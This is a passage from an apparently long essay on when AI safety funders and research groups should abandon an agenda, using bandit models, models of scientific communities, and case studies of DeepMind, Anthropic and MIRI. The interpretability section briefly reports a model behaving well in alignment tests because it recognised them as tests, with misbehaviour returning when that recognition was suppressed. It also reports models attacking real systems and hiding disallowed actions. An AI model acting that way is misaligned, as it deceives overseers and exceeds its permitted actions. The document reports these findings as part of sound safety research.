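Hu and Zou (2025), in *Efficient Resource Allocation in Discrete-time Breakthrough Bandit Models*, assume diminishing returns instead. If the risky option is good, spending a share *a* of the budget on it for one period produces a breakthrough with probability 1 − e^(−λa), where λ measures how easy the task is. With λ = 2, the whole budget gives an 86% chance of a breakthrough, and half the budget gives 63%, nearly three-quarters as much. The efficient plans they describe divide the budget. As long as no breakthrough comes, the risky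 option's share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, because a smaller trial that finds nothing is weaker evidence against the option.

The model has no switching costs and no minimum team size. A real funder would have to stop at some point, since a tenth of a researcher's time is of little use. For agendas that work only at scale, the threshold stays close to 37.5%.

### Large jumps and gradual shifts

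A funder who can divide a budget must decide how much to move as well as when, and the answer depends on how the switching cost varies with the amount moved.

Some switching costs are the same however much money the funder moves. It has to study the new area, find someone to run the programme and agree on a strategy whether it spends 5% of its budget there or 50%. Four small moves incur these costs four times, so it is better to wait until one large move is justified.

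Other switching costs rise steeply with the amount of money moved. The first few researchers a funder recruits for the rival agenda probably work on something similar already, while later ones need retraining or a large inducement. Suppose the cost grows with the square of the amount moved, and moving 10% of the budget costs 1 unit. Moving 40% at once then costs 16 units, while four moves of 10% cost 4. The funder should spread the change over several years, but not too many, because it loses something each year that part of its budget is in the wrong place.

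The next table compares the two cases. Each year, unexpected good news about the rival raises the share of the budget it ought to have by five percentage points. With a fixed cost, the funder in this example acts only when the gap exceeds ten points. With a rising cost, it closes half the gap every year. (At β = 0.9, that is the best plan if closing a gap in one go costs 1.8 times as much as leaving it open for a year.)

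| Year | Share the rival ought to have | Actual share, fixed cost per move | Actual share, rising cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 10% | 0% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 15% | 15% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 20% | 15% | 15.3% |
| 5 | 25% | 15% | 20.2% |
| 6 | 30% | 30% | 25.1% |

Both funders are following the best policy for their costs, although an outsider might think the first was ignoring the evidence in years 1 and 2 and the second was too timid in every year. Most funders face both kinds of cost, which favours one deliberate decision to enter a new area followed by several years of gradual growth.

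### Sending new money to the rival

A funder with a growing budget can change its priorities without making any researchers switch agendas. Suppose it spends $10 million a year, all on the incumbent agenda, and its budget grows by 30% a year. It can keep the incumbent's funding constant and give all the new money to the rival.

| Year | Total budget | Incumbent | Rival | Incumbent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
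| 0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $0 | 100% |
| 1 | $13.0 million | $10.0 million | $3.0 million | 77% |
| 2 | $16.9 million | $10.0 million | $6.9 million | 59% |
| 3 | $22.0 million | $10.0 million | $12.0 million | 46% |

The incumbent's share halves in about 2.6 years without any grantee losing funding or any researcher changing field. At 10% growth, it would take 7.3 years. A funder with a flat budget can do something similar through staff turnover. If 15% of the incumbent's researchers leave each year and the funder hires their replacements for the rival, the incumbent's share halves in 4.3 years.

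A funder also needs less evidence to start a new team on the rival agenda than to move an existing team there. In the running example, suppose the funder must recruit a new team whichever agenda it chooses, at a cost of 1. Starting the team on the incumbent is worth 5 − 1 = 4. Starting it on the rival is worth 9 if the rival is sound and 2.6 if it isn't, after the same cost, so the rival is the better choice when its chance of being sound exceeds 1.4/6.4, or 21.9%. An existing team on the incumbent should move only if that chance exceeds 37.5%. Between those two figures, the funder should leave its old team where it is and put the new one on the rival, because the new team incurs the cost on either agenda and the old team incurs it only by moving.

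Growth is a poor reason to keep paying for an agenda that has failed. If the incumbent yields nothing, holding its budget constant for three years wastes $30 million. The gradual approach is also slow for a funder that expects only five more years of influence.

### Waiting for someone else to try

Funders who follow the same field can learn from each other's trials. Patrick Bolton and Christopher Harris (1999) began the study of this problem, which economists call strategic experimentation. Several players face the same bandit and see each other's results. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a type of public good, because the explorer bears the cost and the whole group benefits. Players therefore explore less than would be best for the group. Bolton and Harris also found an opposing effect, in which a player may explore now because good news would encourage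 others to explore later.

The running example shows how much free-riding can reduce what funders gain. Two identical funders back the incumbent, and the rival has an even chance of being sound. As calculated earlier, a funder can expect 5.8 if it tests the rival now, 6.8 if it waits for the other's result, and 5 if it stays with the incumbent forever. Each would rather test the rival than leave it untested, but would prefer that the other test it.

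If they can agree on who goes first, the test starts at once. If they can't, there is an equilibrium in which each starts the test with the same probability q every year. For both to be willing to leave it to chance, testing and waiting must be worth the same:

5.8 = 6.8q + (0.5 + 0.9 × 5.8)(1 − q).

The solution is q = 7.4%, the chance that each funder starts the test in a given year. The chance that at least one of the two starts is then only 14% a year, so the test begins six years late on average. With ten funders the average delay is eleven years, because each has more funders to rely on. Compared with starting at once, the two funders together lose the equivalent of one year's output from a fully successful agenda.

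They could avoid this by sharing the cost. If the waiting funder paid the other 0.5, both could expect 6.3. Hu and Zou reach a similar conclusion for teams whose members cannot see each other's effort. Left to themselves, the members free-ride and procrastinate, but a contract that adjusts each member's share of the reward over time can restore efficient effort. Research funders rarely have a profit to share, but they can pay jointly for a pilot.

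Funders acting together also need less evidence to justify testing the rival. If there are two, one of them should test it if its chance of being sound exceeds 24%. With ten funders, the threshold is 6.2%, the same as for a single funder using a tenth of its budget.

### When each funder stays only briefly

In those models the players stay indefinitely. In practice, programme officers change jobs, and a research fellowship may last only a few months. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether many short-lived decision-makers can find the better of two arms if each explores a little for its own benefit. Each makes a fixed number of choices, sees the complete record of its predecessors and follows the plan that is best for its own period.

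In bandit models with several decision-makers, their combined exploration is often provably insufficient. Under mild conditions, there is always some chance that the better arm gets a few unlucky results and nobody tries it again, so expected regret grows in proportion to time.

Suppose, for example, that the incumbent's yearly projects are known to succeed 45% of the time, and that every success rate for the rival is initially equally likely. A decision-maker with two years in office tries the rival first. If that project fails, the rival's expected success rate falls to 33%, so the decision-maker returns to the incumbent. Each successor, also with two years in office, would expect 0.80 successes from trying the rival first and 0.90 from staying with the incumbent, so none of them tries the rival again. A rival that really succeeds 80% of the time therefore has a 20% chance of being abandoned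 after a single project. A funder with β = 0.9 would try the rival again, because the rival's Gittins index after one failure is still 0.50, above the incumbent's 0.45.

The theorem guarantees a minimum probability of such failures but does not establish how common they are. That minimum shrinks rapidly as each decision-maker's period gets longer, so the theorem gives more reason to worry about a field run on short appointments than about one with a few long-lived foundations.

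### Stubborn researchers and early consensus

The decision-makers in that model share the same starting beliefs and see the same record, so they give up at the same time. A field whose members disagree may avoid this.

In 1990 the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community can do better when its members don't all choose the theory that looks most likely to be true. According to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), he claimed that scientists who want fame may produce more successful science than those who only want the truth.

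Suppose six researchers can choose between two methods, of which at most one is right. Method A has a 60% chance of being right and method B a 25% chance. Each researcher on the right method has an even chance of finding the answer. If all six choose A, the community has a 59% chance of success. If four choose A and two choose B, the chance is 75%. Suppose also that the researchers want credit, which everyone on the successful method shares equally. When all six are on A, each can expect 9.8% of the credit, but a researcher working alone on B could expect 12.5%, so one of them moves. Nobody else gains by following, and the community's chance of success rises to 71%. The argument assumes that researchers can judge each method's prospects and see how many others are working on it.

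Kevin Zollman's best-known model, published in 2010, supports a similar conclusion without rewards. Each scientist tests whichever of two methods currently seems better and shares the results with neighbours in a network. If everyone sees all the results, a run of unlucky ones can lead the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that communities with fewer connections learned more slowly but were more often right. Stubborn initial beliefs had the same benefit, but combining the two was harmful because the scientists then took too long to agree. Communities benefit from transient diversity, meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends.

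Zollman's example is peptic ulcers. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in the stomach, partly because it used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. Most researchers dropped the bacterial explanation until the late 1970s. It was correct, and two of the scientists who revived it won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

The benefit of having fewer connections depended heavily on the model's settings. In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) ran an earlier version of the model at least 10,000 times for each of many other settings. Zollman had compared methods with success rates of 50% and 50.1%. With ten scientists who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of a sparse network fell below two percentage points when the better method succeeded 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%. The advantage also shrank in larger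 communities. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, a fully connected network was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. A ring, in which each scientist hears from only two others, was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

*Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction* changed Zollman's structural assumptions about what counts as success, how scientists interact and how they choose theories, and found that the effect of connectedness then depended heavily on the context.

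The value of transient diversity is better supported. Rosenstock and colleagues found transient diversity valuable in all the models they discussed, although it matters mainly when the problem is hard, meaning that the community is small, data are scarce and the options are difficult to tell apart. AI safety fits that description fairly well. Rosenstock and colleagues also argue that stubborn or exploratory scientists are a better remedy than poor communication, because such scientists keep testing both options while still using all the available data. Funders should therefore publish negative results and support some researchers who disagree with the majority.

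*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that mechanisms that sustain diversity, such as stubbornness, can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. While the disagreement lasts, some researchers are working on the worse option.

### What happens when a leading scientist dies

These models assume that persistent researchers affect others only through the evidence they produce. A prominent researcher may also discourage others from trying something different. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in biomedicine.

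The study identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. An algorithm that compares the topics of papers, without using citations or co-authorship, defined 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked. The study compared these subfields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists had not died.

After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by about 21% relative to the comparison subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Among papers by non-collaborators, the number that later ranked in the most cited 1% rose by 38%, while the number in the least cited quarter did not increase. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, rather than from the dead scientist's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central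 questions but drew on newer ideas and on literature from outside it.

The timing of a death is largely outside a field's control, and the two groups of subfields had followed similar paths until then. The effect grew over several years, as one would expect if outsiders needed time to enter. This is fairly strong evidence that the leading scientist's presence had been keeping others out.

The reason is less certain. Only three of the 452 had recently served on an NIH grant review panel, and another three had edited journals, so deliberate obstruction by the scientists themselves cannot explain much. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The increase was larger after the deaths of the most-cited scientists (13%) than after the deaths of less-cited ones (4%). It also seemed smaller where surviving collaborators held influential positions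 or the subfield was more tightly knit, but many of these comparisons were statistically weak.

These findings do not show that fields are better off without their leaders. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their papers in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. A dominant scientist may also help a young field by giving it shared methods and assumptions. The subfields that grew most after a death were those where the scientist's work had been losing momentum, which suggests that the harm from a dominant scientist comes late. Azoulay and colleagues draw no policy conclusions and caution against applying the results to fields with a different structure.

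AI safety is younger than most of these subfields, and a few funders pay for much of the work, so its dominant figure could be a funder. If researchers believe that a large foundation will support only its current agenda, they may never propose a rival, and the foundation will see little evidence that it should switch. The foundation could check for this cheaply by setting aside money for proposals outside that agenda.

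### When persistence helps the field

Switching costs tend to preserve the existing division of effort. That is useful if funders began on different agendas and harmful if they all began on the same one.

In the running example with two funders, one funds the incumbent and the other funds the rival. Only the second funder's work can settle whether the rival is sound. Without a switching cost, that funder would leave the rival once the chance that it is sound fell below 9.1%. The switching cost lowers this threshold to 6.25%, which is still too high for the two funders together. The first funder would also benefit from learning that the rival is sound, so the test is worth finishing at any chance above 4%.

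If both funders support the incumbent and the rival has a 30% chance of success, they would do better jointly if one of them tested the rival. The expected gain is 0.60, or about seven months of a fully successful agenda's output. But because of the switching cost, neither will test the rival alone when its chance is below 37.5%, and each has even less reason to if it expects the other to go first. As a result, the field doesn't learn whether the rival works.

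A funder deciding whether to leave an agenda should therefore find out who else is working on it. If the funder is the last backer and nine other funders of the same size would use the answer, the field gains from finishing a decisive one-year test even when the chance of success is just above 1%. The other funders should be willing to help pay for the test. If another group will settle the question within a year anyway, the earlier threshold of 14.3% applies.

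## How AI safety groups have left their agendas

Three AI safety groups have publicly explained why they gave up a major agenda. The interpretability teams at the AI companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved to other work in the same field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wound down its main research programme and later turned to policy and public communication. In each case the researchers' own organisation made the decision, so these are better evidence about organisations than about foundations.

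### The three agendas

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying its internal parts. A network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so its developers can't read it like an ordinary program. The ambitious version of the field aims for a nearly complete account of what those numbers do, which would let developers check, without relying on a model's answers, whether it was planning to deceive them.

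By 2023 many researchers had concluded that neurons, a network's basic units, were the wrong thing to study, because a single neuron often responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them in overlapping combinations. To undo this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites the activity at one point in the original network as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. Anthropic's team published an influential paper on sparse autoencoders in 2023, and DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 working on them.

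MIRI's agenda had little to do with existing models. In 2017, MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to current ways of training neural networks. It kept most of this work private.

### What counted against them

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepMind's team learned little in its first six months about whether sparse autoencoders would work. The team measured how accurately an autoencoder could reproduce a model's activity from a few features. New designs improved the score, but nobody knew what score would be good enough. An improvement that would probably happen whether or not the agenda is sound is very weak evidence that it is sound. If each improvement were 95% likely for a sound agenda and 90% likely for an unsound one, ten independent improvements would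 multiply the odds that the agenda is sound by only 1.7.

The team learned much more from predictions that could fail. It expected a classifier built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing selected knowledge from a model. If a sound method would pass such a test 70% of the time and an unsound one 20%, a single failure would outweigh all ten improvements. The team reported its negative results in March 2025 and made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

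Work at Anthropic supported the same conclusion. The company had found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in its existing alignment tests, largely because the model had become good at recognising them as tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey weakened this recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's internal activity, and misbehaviour reappeared at a rate of about 8%. The best pattern came from comparing the model's activity on just two prompts. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had put a lot of effort into, did no better.

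Nanda and colleagues also cite disappointing progress, by their own team and others, toward the larger goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The autoencoders' errors show no sign of going away. Networks also compensate when an experimenter disables one part, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. In December 2025 the team announced that it had moved to "pragmatic" interpretability, which measures progress by performance on safety-related tasks.

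Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later, but more because other work had become more valuable. Lindsey (2026) acknowledges in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. But models had also become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers could learn less by reading it. Some models had attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators needed to know why. The team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

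A team can be right to make this kind of move even if it has learned nothing bad about its old agenda. Suppose an agenda aimed at full understanding has a 60% chance of success and, if it succeeds, yields nothing for five years and then 1 unit a year. Near-term work yields 0.3 units a year from the start. If the team expects ten years of influence (β = 0.9), the long-term agenda is worth 0.6 × 0.9⁵ × 10 = 3.54 and near-term work is worth 3.00. If it expects five years (β = 0.8), the values are 0.98 and 1.50. A team whose expectation falls from ten years to five should therefore move if the switching cost is less than about 0.5 units.

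MIRI's exit rested on its leaders' judgement. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the 2017 programme had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the main focus. Soares didn't know whether the fault lay in the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Adner and Levinthal blamed late exits on the impossibility of proving that a project has failed, but MIRI stopped without such proof.

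Individual researchers have also left their agendas. *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability* argues that if the methods of mechanistic interpretability worked well, researchers should already have mapped many interesting circuits (groups of connected parts that perform a task) in freely available models of moderate size. They had not, and they still disagreed about what a feature is. This is good evidence that the existing methods did not work well, but weaker evidence that better methods could not work.

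### How long they took

| Agenda | Work began | Group announced the change | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind: sparse autoencoders | late 2023 or early 2024 | March 2025 | a little over a year |
| Anthropic: full mechanistic understanding | 2021 | December 2026 | about five years |
| MIRI: new foundations for AI | 2017 | December 2020 | three to four years |

These dates show only roughly how quickly each group responded to evidence. Anthropic's team had been changing its priorities for about a year before the announcement, so the table overstates its delay.

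DeepMind's exit was the quickest, but the team had already heard a serious warning. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a language model's activity at one point with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model no better at predicting text than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that this seemed true to him, but he still guessed that autoencoders could be useful and said that nobody knew how to evaluate them.

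It was reasonable not to abandon the agenda over this warning alone, because an inaccurate copy of a model's activity might still reveal important things about the model. But the warning was a good reason to test directly whether such copies were useful. Nanda and colleagues now think they made significant tactical errors and could have progressed much faster by measuring performance on tasks from the start. This delay matters because a speculative agenda is worth less the longer it takes to test.

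MIRI took another three years to settle on a replacement for its old agenda, announcing in January 2024 that it would put policy and communication before research. An organisation can stop failed work before it has a replacement, so the gap doesn't show that MIRI was slow to leave the old agenda.

### What they could take with them

DeepMind's team kept most of the skills and tools it needed. Nanda and colleagues list several skills that transferred, including manipulating a model's internal activity, investigating why a model behaved in a certain way, and testing competing explanations when nobody knows the right answer. They describe the Sonnet 4.5 project as work that interpretability researchers were best placed to do, even though it aimed to change the model's behaviour rather than understand it. Sparse autoencoders remained useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for,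 such as a model's hidden goal.

Anthropic's team was in much the same position. It still studies the internal activity of the company's own models, and much of its new work is about what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The switching cost for both teams was probably closer to two months of output than to two years, because they kept their employer, their computing power and many of their tools, and didn't have to raise money for the new agenda.

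MIRI could take much less with it into policy work. Its leaders' arguments about the dangers of AI were as useful there as in research, but software engineers hired to build new foundations for AI don't necessarily make good policy analysts. In 2024 the researchers working on agent foundations, MIRI's older and more mathematical agenda, also left to continue that work on their own. MIRI would therefore face a high re-entry cost if it resumed technical research on the same scale.

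### Whether they could go back

DeepMind's team left open the possibility of returning to its earlier agenda. Nanda and colleagues say that they can't rule out success on more ambitious goals, given time and investment, and they don't want everyone to stop. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in the shallow review of AI safety described earlier, estimates that 100 to 200 full-time staff still work on that agenda. DeepMind can learn from their results without funding the work, so leaving is less risky than it would be for an agenda's last backer.

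The most interesting test of whether researchers can return to an abandoned agenda concerns neurons, which much of the field had dropped in favour of sparse autoencoders and similar tools. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original example of superposition, in which an image model seemed to hide information about cars in neurons that detect dogs. Cammarata now says that nothing in the network reads the hidden information, and knows of no published second example of the right kind.

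The later evidence against neurons may have come partly from poor tools and old designs. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. From preliminary checks of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function (counting positive and negative activity separately), 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The exact figures depend on how much weak activity one counts and what counts as one function. In an old image model whose last layer had seemed unreadable, ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

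Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found something similar with a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

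Readable neurons may not let researchers predict how a model will behave in a new situation, which is what safety requires. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) suggests testing the explanations on jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards), nonsense text and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Until the method passes such tests, these results support a new trial of neuron-level research but not a full return to it.

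Research can depart far from the basic bandit model, in which an idle arm never changes. Here, new model designs and better tools raised the value of an agenda while many researchers were working on something else. A group that leaves an agenda should therefore record which tools it used and which obstacles stopped it, so it can later check whether its reasons for leaving still hold.

### The case against leaving

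DeepMind's critics dispute how it measures progress. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* agrees that the field's standards have been too weak, but proposes stricter tests of how well researchers understand a model instead of giving up on full understanding. It attributes the weak standards to incentives. Explaining a circuit to a higher standard may produce a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones, so few people want to do the work. To change that, the field would have to reward rigour for its own sake.

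*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that performance on tasks tends to crowd out understanding. Studying a model's internal activity takes substantial resources, but reviewers compare the results with simpler methods that ignore it. Research survives if it beats those methods, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. The essay's main example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, which translate a model's internal activity into text. The essay objects that users can't trace which part of the activity produced the text, and that the translation may describe thoughts the model never had.

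Anthropic's experience partly answers the essay. Lindsey reports that tools for translating activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors the company already uses, though they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A monitor can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong and nobody fully understands why it works. But a company that wants to rely on one to catch a deceptive model has to know when it fails, which probably requires some of the understanding the critics want to protect.

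Nanda and colleagues recognise the danger of optimising for a poor proxy. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that openly admit to lying would score well on an easy test but fail against real deception. They also allow for curiosity-driven work, but recommend limiting it to a fixed period, about two weeks in their own team, and then looking for a task that would validate the findings. Two weeks may be enough to explore a puzzling behaviour but is far too short to judge a new theory of how networks represent concepts, so a funder interested in such theories needs a longer review period.

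The bandit model can't settle this dispute because it assumes an agreed measure of output. Two people who value understanding differently will assign different yields to the same agenda, and both may be following the best policy by their own standards.

Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, praised people who had taken risks on ambitious safety research that had not worked out, and said that jobs and funding favour less risky projects (*Dan Braun's Shortform*, 2026). Buck Shlegeris, who leads the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall, because the people working on it could have done something better. He also thought that its ambitious mood had made the research worse, and wished that its practitioners had adopted the pragmatic attitude earlier or made more careful claims about their progress. But he did not object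 to ambition as such, and was glad that the Alignment Research Center had pursued its theoretical work. Redwood once did interpretability research and now works mainly on controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, so Shlegeris has relevant experience but also a stake in a rival agenda.

Braun's later replies narrow the disagreement. Braun counts only some interpretability research as ambitious, and would call applying sparse autoencoders to one more problem incremental. Braun says the crux is the expected value of each kind of work, and guesses that ambitious research has a larger advantage than Shlegeris thinks.

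Much of the disagreement may be about how many people the field needed. A speculative agenda can be worth trying even if it will probably fail, but the trial doesn't have to occupy a large part of the field. If interpretability had diminishing returns like those in Hu and Zou's example, the field could have freed half of these researchers and kept nearly three-quarters of the chance of success. Nanda and colleagues gave a similar reason for cutting back on sparse autoencoders, which they thought were useful but not enough to justify the field's level of investment.

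### What funders and training programmes were doing

Money was plentiful while these groups were changing direction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes tens of millions of dollars going into interpretability after its early successes, followed by confusion in 2024 and 2025. By September 2026, funders expected far more money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that another $40 billion a year depended on two AI companies going public. Anthropic had gone public by late November.

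This money could also disappear quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several of the largest safety funders have much of their wealth tied to AI. The first question on Chen's list for funders is how likely a crash is, such as an 80% fall in the leading AI companies' value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher themselves.

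A 10% chance over two years is about 5% a year. If a crash would end a funder's giving altogether, adding this to an existing yearly risk of 10% lowers β from 0.90 to about 0.85 and the expected horizon from ten years to just under seven. With a switching cost of one year's output, the margin that a rival of known yield must offer rises from 0.10 to 0.15 a year. The effect could be the opposite for a funder that kept its money if the crash also slowed AI progress, because safety research would have longer to pay off.

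Another funding problem, according to Braun, is that grantmakers find ambitious proposals hard to judge, because these often lack short-term milestones and come from people without an established record. More money alone does not solve this. Braun thinks Coefficient Giving is trying to overcome the problem (its grant to Resolution supports a portfolio of uncertain bets) and that more varied sources of funding would help. Grantmakers could also ask leading interpretability researchers for more advice, since Braun says these researchers could review far more proposals than they receive.

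Training programmes decide where many new researchers start. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled them by theme. Garg treats each project as a bet on where the field should train its next researchers.

A fellow who hasn't specialised can start on a new agenda about as easily as on an old one, so these programmes should be able to change direction before established teams do. They may still change later, because the mentors who propose the projects are established researchers with switching costs of their own. Programmes could counter this by recruiting some mentors from newer agendas. Counting projects by theme every year, as Garg did for these lists, would show whether fellowships change direction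 before or after the rest of the field.

### Why the delays are hard to interpret

Even a perfectly unbiased organisation in MIRI's position would probably have taken longer than DeepMind's team to leave its agenda. DeepMind's researchers had skills that transferred easily and a test that gave clear results within months, and MIRI had neither. The difference in timing therefore doesn't show that DeepMind's team was more rational or that MIRI was more attached to its plan.

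In the earlier example of a rival that could produce its first result in any year, a switching cost of one year's output delayed the best exit from three fruitless years to four. A bias can cause the same delay. Suppose that returning is free but the funder overestimates the rival, so that it always puts the odds twice as high as the evidence justifies. Each fruitless year halves the odds, so this funder also leaves after four years. An outsider who saw only the dates could not tell the bias from the switching cost. (This is a stronger bias than the one in Arkes and Blumer's experiment, where past spending raised the odds of success by a factor of about 1.35.)

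The sample is also small, and it includes only groups that announced their decisions and gave reasons. Others have changed direction quietly or stayed with a failing agenda and said nothing. The explanations come from people who had to justify their choices afterwards. It is too early to say whether the two interpretability teams chose well, particularly since new evidence on neurons arrived within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

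It is unclear whether anyone has fitted a bandit model with switching costs to AI safety funding. Zhuo fitted a bandit model to real decisions in protein structure research, where laboratories could move between projects with almost no switching cost. Doing the same for AI safety would require better data than this section has, on what each group believed about its agenda each year and how much its output fell after a move.

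Groups could start collecting that information now. DeepMind's prediction about classifiers is a useful model because it was specific enough for the team to see that sparse autoencoders had mostly failed to produce the predicted result. If a team also records the probability it gives its agenda before each such test, others can later check whether it kept the agenda because switching costs were high or because it had stopped learning from its failures.
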